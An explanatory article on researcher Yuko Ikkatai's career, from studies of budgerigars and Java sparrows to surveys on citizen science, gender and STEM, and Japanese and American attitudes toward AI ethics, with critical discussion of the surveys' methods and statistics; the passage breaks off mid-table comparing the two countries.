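# Yuko Ikkatai: a science communication researcher's career and her surveys of attitudes toward AI ethics

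## From bird psychology to science communication, 2009 to 2017

Yuko Ikkatai (一方井祐子) is a Japanese science communication researcher who began as an experimental psychologist studying birds. She is a professor at Tokyo University of Science, in a Department of Science Communication that opened in April 2026. The university lists her research areas as citizen science (research in which the public takes part, for example by collecting or analysing data), open science, and the gender gap in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) education. It does not list AI, but other researchers cite her for her work on it. From 2020 she and her colleagues surveyed how the public judges particular uses of AI, and they converted the answers into scores that allow opinion in Japan to be compared with opinion in the United States or Germany.

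### Science communication and ELSI

Science communication is the practice and study of how scientists, institutions and the public exchange knowledge and views about science. An article for psychologists, published by the Japanese Psychological Association (2026), uses the term more narrowly, for any communication between specialists in science and technology and non-specialists. Its author once helped to edit a general magazine and recalls asking experts to simplify manuscripts that were too technical. The second drafts were almost always harder to read than the first. The author blames the editors, since experts who do not know what makes a text easy to read cannot simplify it on request.

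In that story, knowledge moves only from the expert to the reader. Masataka Watanabe, a science writer at Doshisha University, sees science communication as more reciprocal. People differ in scientific literacy, and by closing the gaps between them they can raise everyone's literacy. In a practical guide, Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT (2017), likewise includes two-way exchange and participation among the conditions for dialogue. It also warns that when communication goes badly, the organisers may have set the wrong problem or chosen means that do not fit their purpose. Opinion surveys, which became Ikkatai's main method, are a way of listening to the public as part of this exchange.

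ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises. The term comes from the Human Genome Project's research programme of 1990. In the standard example, people may object to an insurer seeing the result of a genetic test even if the test is perfectly accurate. The legal issue is whether the law permits the insurer to see it, the ethical issue is whether that is fair, and the social issue is how the practice would affect families or the job market. The MEXT guide lists ELSI alongside dual use (research with both civilian and military applications) as something communicators should consider when putting a subject in context. Ikkatai and her co-authors later based a survey scale for AI on ELSI.

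### Training in psychology

Ikkatai studied psychology at Keio University, a private university in Tokyo. She received her bachelor's degree in 2007 and her master's in 2009, with a thesis on how budgerigars form social relationships, according to Keio University's *Yuko Ikkatai*, a profile page from her doctoral years. Her early conference talks covered related questions, including whether a bird's rank affects how it explores and whether a budgerigar recognises that two others are a pair. She stayed at Keio for her doctoral studies, funded by a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a public funding agency, and holds a PhD in psychology. Kanazawa University, where she worked from 2021, gives the following dates for her posts up to 2017.

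| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| April 2009 – March 2012 | JSPS research fellow |
| May 2012 – March 2013 | Collaborative researcher, Keio University |
| April 2013 – March 2015 | Project researcher, RIKEN (a national research institute), Cognition and Behavior Joint Research Laboratory |
| July 2013 – March 2015 | Project researcher, University of Tokyo, School of Science |
| April 2015 – March 2016 | Postdoctoral researcher in psychology, Aichi University |
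| April 2016 – March 2017 | Project researcher, Science Communication Group, Institute for Integrated Cell-Material Sciences (iCeMS), Kyoto University |
| April – December 2017 | Specially appointed lecturer, Faculty of Education, Shiga University |

Birds remained her subject for some years after the fellowship. KAKEN, the public database of Japanese research grants, lists her as a member of two projects that began in 2013. Kazuo Okanoya led one, which aimed to find less invasive ways of measuring brain activity in birds and rodents. Yoshimasa Seki of Aichi University led the other, on how animals synchronise their movements with what they perceive. Seki had already worked on *Rhythmic synchronization tapping to an audio-visual metronome in budgerigars* (2011), for which the researchers trained eight budgerigars to peck a key at a steady beat. Ikkatai published a paper with Okanoya and Seki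 in 2016 on budgerigars interacting in real time over a telecommunication link. She and Seki also published a paper on whether video of other birds affects how much a bird eats.

### Java sparrows and paintings

Her doctoral work included a study of whether birds prefer some paintings to others. Her co-author was Shigeru Watanabe, a Keio psychologist who had shared the 1995 Ig Nobel prize in psychology for training pigeons to tell Monet from Picasso. The Ig Nobel prizes honor research that first makes people laugh and then makes them think. According to *Japan’s Ig Nobel Prize Winners*, a feature on nippon.com, Watanabe showed two groups of pigeons ten paintings by each artist. One group got food for pecking a key when a Monet appeared and nothing for a Picasso, and the other group had the opposite rule. By the twentieth day the birds could tell the two painters apart with high accuracy,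 and they did as well with paintings by other impressionists and cubists.

Training a pigeon to peck at Monet paintings for food tests whether it can tell them from other pictures, but not whether it likes them. Psychologists treat the value of a picture to an animal as a question of reinforcement. They ask whether the animal will do something, or keep doing it, when its only reward is seeing the picture.

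The sparrow study, published in *Animal Cognition* in 2011, addressed both questions. Improbable Research's *Avian art appreciation advances* (2011) describes the set-up. Ikkatai and Watanabe tested seven Java sparrows with no art training in a long cage with three video screens spaced along it. Two screens showed slideshows of cubist, impressionist and traditional Japanese paintings, and the third showed an abstract pattern as a control. The researchers recorded where each bird perched over time and interpreted a longer stay beside a screen as a preference for what was on it.

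Five of the seven birds perched longer in front of cubist paintings than impressionist ones. Three preferred Japanese paintings to cubist ones, and two preferred the cubist ones. Six showed no clear preference between Japanese and impressionist paintings. In a second experiment, the researchers used food rewards, much as with the pigeons, and found that sparrows could learn to tell the styles apart. Ikkatai and Watanabe called the study the first report that visual artworks have reinforcing properties for non-human animals.

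The finding that five of seven sparrows preferred cubist to impressionist paintings is modest evidence. If each bird had chosen at random, five or more would have favoured cubism about 23% of the time. That comparison is rough and probably too harsh, because the researchers allowed for birds with "no clear preference" and counted a bird as preferring cubism only if its perching leaned that way over repeated observation. Sources also disagree on the number. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Do We Care Whether Animals Appreciate Our Art?* also reports five of seven, but in the later paper *Preference for and Discrimination of Paintings by Mice*, Watanabe gives six of seven, which would lower the probability to about 6%. The six may have been taken by mistake from the comparison of Japanese with impressionist paintings, in which six birds showed no preference.

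Cubist and impressionist pictures differ in outline and contrast as well as artistic style, so a sparrow could favour one set for its sharp edges. Watanabe (2018), in *Animal Aesthetics*, reported that trained pigeons rely on local details of a painting rather than its overall composition. Watanabe also noted problems with using media in animal experiments. An obvious one is that video screens mix their colours for human eyes, and birds see colour differently. Watanabe still described the evidence on paintings as rewards for animals as limited, with the Java sparrows as the positive case.

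### Budgerigars after a fight

In her other main line of bird research, Ikkatai studied what budgerigars do after aggression. Primatologists had long known that some animals seek friendly contact soon after a fight. Researchers call this reconciliation when it is between the two former opponents, and third-party affiliation when it is between one of them and a bystander. For a while, birds seemed to lack reconciliation. One proposed explanation was that birds and mammals handle conflict differently. Another was that birds rarely fight the partners they value, and so have little need to reconcile.

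Fraser and Bugnyar (2011), in *Ravens Reconcile after Aggressive Conflicts with Valuable Partners*, found that young ravens in a captive group reconciled after fights. Birds with a valuable relationship were more likely to reconcile, and opponents that had reconciled were less likely to fight again. Ikkatai was working on the same problem in a parrot, the budgerigar. In September 2010 she presented a poster in Vienna on the birds' friendly behaviour after conflict, and a short chapter followed, *Reconciliation with Pair-bon Partner in Budgerigar, Melopsittacus undulates* (Ikkatai and Watanabe, 2012). The full study came out four years later.

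Ikkatai, Watanabe and Izawa (2016), in *Reconciliation and third-party affiliation in pair-bond budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, reported that paired budgerigars, which mate for life, show both reconciliation (friendly contact between opponents after a fight) and third-party affiliation (friendly contact between a bird that has fought and a bystander). Males started both kinds of contact more often than females did. For reconciliation, however, comparing behaviour after fights with behaviour at other times gave evidence against the idea that males act as peacemakers. Female budgerigars are dominant over males, and males usually make the first friendly approach anyway, so a male who approaches his mate after they have fought may be doing no more than he does on an ordinary day.

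Third-party contact did differ from the everyday pattern after fights. Winners started it more often than usual, and so did bystander males towards females that had lost. Males that had lost started it less often. Ikkatai and colleagues suggested from this that the contact works as a signal and reduces stress. The difference is good evidence that the fight changed the birds' behaviour, but the claim about stress is more of an inference, because who approaches whom is not a measure of how stressed either bird is.

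In a 2015 paper in *NeuroReport*, Ikkatai and Watanabe proposed the surface temperature of the eye as an indicator of stress in budgerigars. A thermal camera can measure it without anyone touching the bird. The change was about 1°C, and many thermal cameras are accurate only to within one degree or worse, so the method is hard to use for comparing one bird with another.

### The change of field

Ikkatai published papers on birds until 2016, but by then she was also publishing on science and the public. The earliest such paper in Kanazawa University's list of her work is *Public interest and expectation for science: Comparative study of eight scientific fields*, from June 2012. It came out three months after her JSPS fellowship ended, so she probably did at least some of the work while still a doctoral researcher on birds. The university's entry names no authors, so it is unclear how much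 she contributed or whether she was already working with Hiromi Yokoyama, the science communication researcher whose group she later joined.

Ikkatai's next paper with Yokoyama, *What Could Science Communicators Do After the Great East Japan Earthquake?*, appeared in the *Japanese Journal of Science Communication* in July 2016. The earthquake of March 2011 set off a tsunami and the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and people suddenly needed to make sense of radiation doses and expert disagreement. Masataka Watanabe at Doshisha argues that disasters like these broke a myth that science can do anything, and that communicators now have to help people discuss what it can and cannot be expected to do.

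Hokkaido University, Waseda University and the University of Tokyo had each already set up a programme to train science communicators or science journalists. Reiko Kuroda had led the Tokyo programme from 2005. Graduates of all three spoke at a 2021 symposium held by KOMEX, a University of Tokyo body for liberal arts education. One of the symposium's three parts dealt with the earthquake and Covid-19. Ikkatai's listed education is entirely in psychology, so she seems to have learned science communication by working in it.

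Her first post with science communication in its name was at Kyoto University's iCeMS, from April 2016. According to the PCST Network, an international association for science communication, Kei Kano, a life scientist by training, was an associate professor in the same iCeMS group before becoming a professor in Shiga University's Faculty of Education, where Ikkatai taught in 2017. The network gives no dates for Kano's time in Kyoto, so the two may not have overlapped there. They were working together by 2017, when they and Eri Mizumachi published an assessment of the scientific knowledge of high school students on a hands-on inquiry programme. They based the assessment on the framework of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Kano later took part in the studies of gender and STEM that Ikkatai ran with Yokoyama.

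In the same year Ikkatai won the first research grant in her own name, for a project on "crowd science", research that draws on large numbers of people through the internet. The project title presented this as a new kind of natural history. In 2017 she gave a talk called "A bird's-eye view of open science", and in 2018 she published an article under the same title that used public participation in bird research as its example.

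None of these documents contains Ikkatai's own explanation for the change, but they show that her bird research and her work on science communication overlapped. The survey paper of 2012 came before most of her published bird research, and the earthquake paper appeared in the same year as the budgerigar study. She also stayed involved in animal behaviour afterwards. On researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, she lists videos she made from 2019 onwards to explain articles in the *Journal of Ethology*, on subjects from ants to whale sharks. She is also a member of Seki's new project on parrots that live with people, which runs from 2025 to 2027.

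The sources differ slightly on where Ikkatai worked in 2017. Kanazawa University lists her at Shiga from April to December and at the University of Tokyo from January 2018. KAKEN lists RIKEN and the University of Tokyo for fiscal 2017, but not Shiga. The Tokyo entry is consistent with Kanazawa's dates because Japan's fiscal 2017 ran until March 2018. The RIKEN entry is harder to explain, since Kanazawa dates the end of that post to March 2015. KAKEN compiles past affiliations from grant records, so the entry could reflect an additional appointment or an out-of-date form. Kanazawa's list is the better guide to the months, and by that list Ikkatai joined Yokoyama's group at the Kavli Institute for the Physics and Mathematics of the Universe (Kavli IPMU) in January 2018.

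## Surveys of science and the public at Kavli IPMU, 2018 to 2021

Ikkatai worked at Kavli IPMU as a project researcher until September 2021. A group that surveys public opinion is unusual in an institute for physics and mathematics. Kavli IPMU probably had one because research in these fields depends on public money and on young people choosing to study them. The group worked on both problems. Yokoyama, Yuki Akimoto and Ikkatai later contributed to *Big Science in the 21st Century* (2023), a book on the economic and social effects of large research projects. The group also spent three years researching why so few women in Japan study physics and mathematics.

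Hiromi Yokoyama is a professor of science communication at the University of Tokyo. In *Hiromi Yokoyama*, a PCST Network profile in her own words, she lists projects on AI, climate ethics, trust in science and women in science, as well as reports she prepared to guide Japanese policy on science communication. She also argues there that social norms rooted in Confucianism and Buddhism could help science communicators build empathy without direct appeals. The surveys reflect her interest in national differences, comparing Japan with England on gender and later with other countries on AI.

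Most of these studies used online panels. A research company emailed people who had signed up to answer questionnaires, usually aiming for a sample that matched the Japanese population by age and sex. Respondents rated statements on five-point scales, and collecting the answers took one to three days. Online panels leave out people who do not use the internet, and some members click through without reading. The AI surveys that began in September 2020 reused both the panels and the five-point scales.

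### Crowdfunding

Ikkatai's first papers from the group were about academic crowdfunding, in which researchers ask the public for small contributions over the internet. The practice was still rare in Japan. In *Science crowdfunding in Japan*, Ikkatai and Yokoyama reported that by September 2017 the Japanese site academist had funded 41 projects with about 57.7 million yen, and the American site Experiment.com had funded 730 with about $7.5 million. Average funding per project was similar, at about 1.4 million yen (roughly $13,000) on academist and $10,300 on Experiment.com.

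Researchers who apply for a government grant normally go through peer review, in which other specialists judge the proposal. Crowdfunding mostly skips this step. Ikkatai, Yokoyama and Euan McKay, who worked in the University of Tokyo's public relations division, studied whether crowdfunded research should be reviewed too. They surveyed the public in August 2016, more than a year before Ikkatai joined the group. About 30% of respondents wanted expert review, another 13% wanted recommendations from other researchers, and about half saw no need for either. (The published sample size is 950, but the counts by age and by answer both add up to 1,035.) Many respondents knew little about crowdfunding or peer review, so the questionnaire included a diagram and an article explaining them. Some respondents therefore probably formed their opinions while taking the survey.

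The three also surveyed 20 researchers who had tried crowdfunding, and only two wanted peer review. Others worried that reviewers would reject original projects or favour the kind of work that public grants already pay for. About 90% of the 20 had succeeded in raising money, so they had little reason to want another requirement. The sample is also very small. If researchers wanted peer review at the same rate as the public, about 4% of samples of 20 would include two or fewer who wanted it.

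In *日本の研究者たちは何を重視してクラウドファンディングへの支援を呼びかけたか*, Ikkatai, McKay and Yokoyama (2018) studied how researchers appealed for crowdfunding support. They found that 80% of the researchers thought it most important to convey what was interesting about their research. The researchers' main motive was funding, and information flowed mostly from them to the public, although crowdfunding could also be a form of two-way science communication because backers can question the researchers they support.

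### Who wants to join citizen science

Ikkatai had meanwhile been studying citizen science with Eiri Ono of Kyoto University and Teruaki Enoto, who studies radiation from thunderclouds. *Increasing crowd science projects in Japan* (Ono, Ikkatai and Enoto, 2018) reviewed six Japanese online projects. Such projects can do work that a few specialists could not. In one, about 5,000 people transcribed more than six million characters from old documents about disasters.

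Ikkatai, Ono and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,034 Japanese people aged 15 and over in September 2018 about their interest in science and their willingness to take part in citizen science (*シチズンサイエンスへの参加意欲と科学・技術に対する関心の関係*). Only 11 said they had ever taken part, and the true number was probably lower, because their examples included an evacuation drill and an arithmetic contest. When asked whether they would like to join a project, 19% said yes, 45% said no and 36% did not know.

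The researchers sorted respondents by their interest in science, using three questions from the state government of Victoria, Australia, about whether they were interested in science and technology, looked up information about it, and could find and understand what they looked for. In the most interested group, 41.6% wanted to join a project, compared with 11.3% in the middle group, which made up about half the sample, and 3.3% in the least interested group. The gap is large enough that an open call for volunteers will mostly reach people who already like science. Ikkatai and her colleagues later divided the public into segments again in their work on AI.

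The most common motive was intellectual curiosity, which 47% chose. Only 12% chose contributing to science, although that was the top reason among volunteers for Galaxy Zoo, a project in which the public classifies galaxy images. Ikkatai and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from experience, since almost none of their respondents had taken part in a project. An earlier survey of 90 visitors to a Kyoto University open day also put curiosity first, but nobody in that sample had low interest in science.

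Saying yes in a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to taking part, so 19% is probably closer to an upper limit than to the share who would do so. The 36% who did not know are also hard to interpret, because they may have been unsure about citizen science in general or wanted to hear about a particular project first. The survey had no check for people who answered without reading the questions.

### The Thundercloud Project

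Ikkatai also helped run the Thundercloud Project, a citizen science project that measures gamma rays from winter storms on Japan's northwest coast. Strong electric fields in a thundercloud can accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light, and the electrons give off gamma rays when they pass close to atomic nuclei in the air. Physicists want to know whether these electrons help start lightning.

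The project began in 2015. Takayuki Yuasa, Yuuki Wada and colleagues, with Ikkatai as the last of 13 authors, described its first four winters in *Thundercloud Project* (2020). They built detectors small enough to fit in a suitcase and placed 15 in four cities in Ishikawa and Niigata prefectures. The detectors recorded 46 long gamma-ray bursts and 5 short ones. On 11 February 2017, a long burst stopped abruptly as a lightning discharge developed about 700 metres away, which suggests that lightning can shut down the acceleration.

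Mapping the radiation from a cloud takes many detectors because each measures only what passes near it. Residents help by hosting detectors. KAKEN lists a grant for 2020 and 2021, led by Enoto, to use citizen science to work out when thunderclouds produce radiation. In July 2023 Miwa Tsurumi, Enoto, Ikkatai and 16 others published a result from the network in *Geophysical Research Letters*. They observed a gamma-ray glow, the long-lasting kind of emission, and found that a lightning flash started near the region where electrons were accelerating. This fits the idea that these electrons help trigger lightning, but the evidence is a single flash, and a strong electric field could have caused both the glow and the flash.

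Hosting a detector takes little effort from volunteers, and would probably belong at the lowest level of a four-level scheme that Ikkatai and her colleagues cite in their citizen science survey. People at that level act as sensors, while those at the highest level help define the problem and analyse the data. Ikkatai later studied how researchers' and residents' views of the project differ. Since 2024 she has held a grant on AI in citizen science.

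### The masculine image of physics

The group's gender research started from the question of why so few women in Japan study physics and mathematics at university. In 2019 women made up only 15.5% of university students in physics and 19.1% in mathematics, although Japanese girls do about as well as boys in science tests. A 2015 international study found no significant gap in mathematics either, but a 2018 test of 15-year-olds found boys ahead by 532 points to 522. Yokoyama led the project, and Ikkatai was first author on most of the papers. Their co-authors were McKay, Kei Kano of Shiga University, the education economist Atsushi Inoue, and Azusa Minamizaki, a science communication researcher at Nagoya University.

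In March 2018 they asked 1,086 adults how well 18 academic fields suited women and how well they suited men. The gap between the two five-point ratings was largest in favour of women for nursing (0.77) and in favour of men for mechanical engineering (0.65). Respondents also completed SESRA-S, a 15-item scale of attitudes to gender roles, with statements such as "women at home and men at work". These attitudes were related to views of men's suitability in 14 of the 18 fields, but to views of women's suitability in only four. The least egalitarian group had just 29 people, so the details are uncertain.

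In a second survey, in June 2019, 791 adults rated six fields from feminine (1) to masculine (5). On average, they rated all six as more masculine than neutral. The table shows how far each average was from neutral in standard deviations (a measure of how much respondents' ratings varied), calculated from the published test statistics.

| Field | Distance from neutral towards masculine | Women among first-year students, 2017 |
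|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineering | 1.20 | 5% |
| Physics | 0.91 | 16% |
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 20% |
| Information science | 0.69 | no official figure |
| Chemistry | 0.46 | 31% |
| Biology | 0.17 | 38% |

By the usual rules of thumb, the figure for mechanical engineering is very large and the one for biology is small. The more masculine a field's image, the fewer women study it. This could be because the image puts women off, or because people see few women in a field and conclude that it is masculine. A survey at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Women rated every field except physics as more masculine than men did, so the image is not just men's view of their own subjects.

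Yokoyama's group next tried to explain the masculine image of mathematics and physics. Sapna Cheryan and colleagues at the University of Washington had proposed three reasons why few women in the United States study subjects such as physics and computer science: a masculine culture in the field, too little early experience of it, and women's lower confidence in their own ability. Yokoyama's group added a fourth, the social climate around gender roles. They tested the new model on 1,177 adults in Japan and 1,082 in England, according to Kavli IPMU's press release *数学・物理の男性イメージを説明する新モデルを検証* (2021).

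In Japan, people saw physics and mathematics as more masculine if they thought the jobs these subjects lead to suit men, believed women have less mathematical ability, or thought people who study these subjects are clever. The new factor also mattered, but differently in each country. Japanese respondents who disagreed that women should be intellectual were more likely to see mathematics as masculine. In England, respondents who had heard that choosing certain subjects makes a person less attractive to the opposite sex were more likely to see both fields as masculine. Yokoyama concluded in Kavli IPMU's *Social context affects gendered views of STEM subjects in England and Japan* (2021) that there is no "one size fits all" solution.

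The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Kavli IPMU reported which links were statistically significant but not how strong they were. A link that is significant in Japan but not in England may be about as strong in both, and only a direct test of the difference could show otherwise. The group also found some similar views in Japan and the UK. In another of its surveys, *Gendered image of STEM competencies* (2021), people in both countries saw logical thinking and mathematical ability as more masculine and understanding society's needs as more feminine.

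### An experiment with students and parents

The group also ran an experiment, because surveys like these cannot show what would change people's minds. Ikkatai, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of providing gender equality information on students’ motivations to choose STEM*, recruited 1,089 first-year junior high school students, each with one parent. Most Japanese students choose between science and humanities in high school, and few switch afterwards, so the researchers wanted to reach them before they chose.

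In March 2020 they randomly assigned each pair to one of four groups. The control group read a short text about social media. The other three groups read about jobs in STEM, and two of them also read a second text, one on gender equality in Japanese society and the other on girls being good at mathematics. Children rated their motivation to study STEM before and after reading, and parents rated their motivation to encourage it. In the later AI surveys, people also read a short text, this time describing a use of AI, and then gave ratings.

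The table gives the change in each group compared with the control group, in points on the five-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Texts | Children's motivation | Parents' motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.24) | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.21) |
| Jobs and society | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.29) | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Jobs and mathematics | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.35) | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25) |

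All three versions raised children's motivation slightly, from an average near the middle of the scale, and the researchers found no sign that the effect differed between boys and girls. For parents, only the combination of jobs and mathematics had a significant effect. Ikkatai and colleagues recommend adding the message about girls and mathematics to the careers information that schools already provide. But they compared each group with the control group, not with the group that read only about jobs. The intervals for children overlap considerably, so the experiment is weak evidence that the second text adds anything.

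It is also unclear how many children took in what they read. In the jobs-only group, 52% correctly answered a yes-or-no question about the text after reading it, up from 45% beforehand. Guessing would give 50%. Motivation rose more among those who answered correctly, which could mean that the text motivates children who actually read it, or that attentive children are easier to persuade. Some children may also have raised their second rating because they could tell what the researchers hoped for. The session lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers did not track which subjects the children later chose in high school.

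## The first AI ethics surveys, 2020 to 2022

In September 2020 Yokoyama's group began surveying the public about AI. The group aimed to score the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) that AI raises, according to the University of Tokyo project page *Score EISI-Score ethical issues such as AI*. Governments were writing guidelines for AI, but few researchers had measured how serious the public thought the problems were. In the 2022 Kavli IPMU press release *AI 技術に対する社会の態度を「オクタゴン測定」で数値化*, the group said it wanted scientists to understand these concerns while a technology was still in development. It also said it wanted countries to be able to compare the concerns.

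One of the examples came from a 2019 Japanese music programme that showed a new performance by Misora Hibari, a famous singer who had died in 1989. AI researchers had reproduced her voice with deep learning, and a hologram of her sang a new song and spoke briefly to the audience. The Japanese media then debated the ethical limits of such work. The group took the themes for one of its surveys from a 2020 review by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, which found eight common themes in 36 AI guidelines.

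Yokoyama's collaborators were Ikkatai, Tilman Hartwig and Naohiro Takanashi. Hartwig was an assistant professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Physics of Intelligence, and Takanashi worked in the office of the university's Executive Management Program. Hartwig and Ikkatai share equal credit for *Artificial intelligence ELSI score for science and technology* (2022). According to its statement of contributions, all four built the surveys and interpreted the results, and Hartwig analysed the data. This paper and the group's other AI paper came out in January 2022, three months after Ikkatai moved to Kanazawa.

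### Four dilemmas

Both surveys used the same four dilemma scenarios. In each short text, a researcher describes the benefits of one use of AI and the worries about it, then asks whether to continue the research.

| Scenario | Benefit | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | A dead singer can perform new songs | The singer never gave permission, and the project may harm their reputation |
| Shopping | Customers easily find products they like | Companies steer people's behaviour and tastes without their knowledge |
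| Weapons | Fewer soldiers are in danger, and attacks may be deadlier | AI kills people, and legal liability for a malfunction is unsettled |
| Crime prediction | Society can prevent crimes such as theft and murder | Personal data becomes a means of surveillance, and people lose rights because of a prediction |

Psychologists have long used dilemmas like these to study moral reasoning, including in the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire published in 1974. Other researchers later wrote versions of the test for particular professions, such as pharmacy. Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology in society, and Haruka Maeda commented on the design of the AI scenarios.

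The texts are worded in a way that favours approval. After the worries, each researcher points out that the technology, or something like it, is already in use, predicts that society will accept it, and only then asks, "May I continue on with this research?" Because all four texts have this structure, it probably affects the overall level of approval more than it affects the differences between scenarios. It could still distort comparisons between countries. For example, the weapons researcher predicts that unmanned weapons will serve "national interests", a phrase that may appeal more to Americans than to Japanese.

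### Octagon measurement

In an octagon measurement, respondents rate a scenario on Fjeld's eight themes: privacy, safety and security, accountability, professional responsibility, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, human control of technology, and the promotion of human values. Each rating runs from 1 (fine as it is) to 5 (needs far more consideration than it gets now), and the researchers plot the ratings on an eight-sided chart.

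Respondents were judging how much more care a technology needs than it gets now, although the University of Tokyo's *Measuring trust in AI* (2022) presents the results as a measure of trust. To answer, they needed to know roughly how much care weapons developers or online shops already take, and most people have little idea. The scale also has no option for less care. It is therefore better for comparing scenarios than for judging how worried people are overall.

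The group surveyed 1,029 people in Japan, aged 20 to 69, between 10 and 14 September 2020. Weapons scored high on every theme except privacy. The weapons text does not mention personal data, so the exception suggests that people considered each theme separately rather than giving bad marks on every theme to a use of AI they disliked. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of 251 studies, cites the survey as evidence that ethical concerns about AI depend partly on context.

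Older people were more negative in every scenario, while women and people who knew more about AI were more negative only in some scenarios or on some themes. Yokoyama said that earlier studies had found the same groups more wary of other risks, but she had expected AI to be different because it had become so common.

A later Japanese survey, *Emotional AI in education and toys*, covered the use of emotion-reading AI in schools and smart toys. It also found that older people were less receptive and that women were more concerned about privacy, accuracy and bias. But people who rated their own knowledge of the technology highly were more accepting of it. Self-rated knowledge partly reflects confidence, which might explain the difference. These uses of AI were also much less threatening than weapons.

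In *Octagon measurement*, Ikkatai, Hartwig and colleagues caution that researchers need to explain the eight themes carefully to respondents. Hartwig said that many AI topics had needed more explanation than the team expected. Someone new to the subject may not see how accountability differs from professional responsibility, for instance. People may also rate a theme when asked, even if they have never thought about it. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a German study that discusses the octagon results, found only limited evidence in earlier surveys that the public thinks about ethical issues in AI.

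### The ELSI score

For their other survey, the group wrote a scale of 13 questions, the ELSI score. One question asks whether people agree with the research. The researchers based the other twelve on a 1990 scale for business ethics, with four questions each on ethical, social and legal issues. The ethical questions include whether the research is fair, and the social ones whether it is favourable from a cultural, traditional, religious or public perspective. Only one of the legal questions mentions laws. The other three ask whether there is enough transparency and enough explanation to society and to individuals, so people who give a bad "legal" score may be complaining about communication.

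Respondents answered each question on a seven-point scale, where 1 was the most favourable answer. The survey reached 1,108 people in Japan from 2 to 4 September 2020 and 1,063 in the United States from 7 to 15 September. Both samples covered ages 20 to 69 and matched the national population by age, gender and location.

The researchers then used decision trees to find which information best predicts someone's answers. A decision tree divides people into groups by one characteristic at a time, such as country or age, so that the answers in each group are as close as possible to all positive or all negative. Entropy measures how mixed a group's answers are. It is 0 if everyone gave the same answer and 1 if half the answers are positive and half are negative. If p is the share of positive answers, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

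Hartwig and Ikkatai's paper works through an example, on whether autonomous weapons are favourable from a public perspective. It uses 892 answers, of which 417 are favourable and 475 unfavourable, with an entropy of 0.997. Dividing them by country gives two less mixed groups:

| Group | Favourable | Unfavourable | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 71 | 282 | 0.724 |
| United States | 346 | 193 | 0.941 |

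The average entropy, weighted by group size, is (353/892) × 0.724 + (539/892) × 0.941 = 0.855. Knowing the country therefore lowers the entropy by 0.997 − 0.855 = 0.142. A characteristic's feature importance is the sum of these reductions at every split that uses it, each weighted by the share of answers at that split. The researchers built 52 trees, one for each question in each scenario, and gave the more accurate trees more weight. Most of the 52 trees predicted between 70% and 90% of answers correctly.

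These trees leave out about 60% of the sample, because the researchers counted answers of 1 and 2 as positive and 6 and 7 as negative, and dropped those from 3 to 5. Japanese respondents chose the midpoint 36% of the time and Americans 20%, so the Japanese sample shrank more, and it makes up 51% of the people surveyed but only 40% of the answers in the example. The trees therefore describe people with strong opinions, who are less typical of the public in Japan than in the United States. Hartwig and Ikkatai report that dropping the middle answers did not affect the final results, but they give no figures for the check.

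The group also used trees to shorten the questionnaire. This time they predicted each answer from a person's 51 other answers. Three questions were the most useful:

- whether the research is ethically correct
- whether it is favourable from a traditional perspective
- whether policies and laws are sufficiently established

As a check, the researchers used each of the 286 possible sets of three questions to predict the answers to the other ten, using linear regression. The best tenth of these sets tended to contain one question each from the ethical, social and legal groups. That is good evidence for taking one question from each group, but weaker evidence for these particular three. For example, the question on fairness also had a high feature importance, but the researchers left it out because it added little once they had the one on ethical correctness.

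Answers to the twelve ELSI questions were also closely related. Each correlated at between 0.77 and 0.92 with the total score for its scenario, so many people may have been expressing the same general like or dislike twelve times. If so, three questions can predict the rest quite well even if they do not capture three distinct kinds of concern. Hartwig and Ikkatai left it to a future study to test whether the short version gives similar results to the full one. The group used the three questions in its next survey, which added Germany.

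### Country, age and gender

Country had the highest feature importance, at 30.7%, followed by age at 29.5%, the score on a short AI quiz at 18.0% and occupation at 6.5%. Education had 1.1% and gender 0.7%. These percentages are shares of all the sorting that the trees did. They do not mean that country explains 30.7% of people's attitudes, or show which groups are more negative.

The shares also depend on which other characteristics are available. In Japan, 49% of respondents got all three quiz questions right, compared with 28% in the United States, so a quiz score partly indicates a respondent's country. Hartwig and Ikkatai similarly suggest that the quiz may have absorbed the effect of education. They recommend using a better test of AI knowledge and, given how much age mattered, including people over 69.

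The low figure for gender is compatible with the octagon survey, in which women were more negative on some themes. A significance test checks whether a difference could easily be due to chance, while a decision tree measures how much a variable helps predict the answer. Suppose that 55% of 500 women and 45% of 500 men are negative about a scenario. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 0.15% of the time, so it is clearly significant. But knowing someone's gender would lower the entropy only from 1 to 0.993, a gain of 0.007. In the weapons example, the gain from knowing someone's country was twenty times as large.

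Gender also competed with country as a predictor in the ELSI survey's trees, whereas the octagon survey covered only Japan. The trees averaged over 52 questions, which dilutes an effect limited to a few of them. The two surveys are therefore compatible, because gender can make a small but real difference to some answers and still be of little use for predicting what a particular person thinks.

### Comparing Japan and the United States

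Japanese respondents were more negative than Americans on 50 of the 52 averages. The table gives the averages for agreement with the research and for the three questions in the short version, with Japan first. Higher numbers are more negative, and 4 is neutral.

| Scenario | Agreement | Ethics | Tradition | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | 4.08 / 4.17 | 4.25 / 4.18 | 4.16 / 4.08 | 4.46 / 4.01 |
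| Shopping | 3.85 / 3.68 | 3.97 / 3.53 | 4.02 / 3.65 | 4.43 / 3.68 |
| Weapons | 4.84 / 3.92 | 4.81 / 3.73 | 4.72 / 3.80 | 5.09 / 3.84 |
| Crime prediction | 4.10 / 4.31 | 4.16 / 4.06 | 4.19 / 4.12 | 4.68 / 4.09 |

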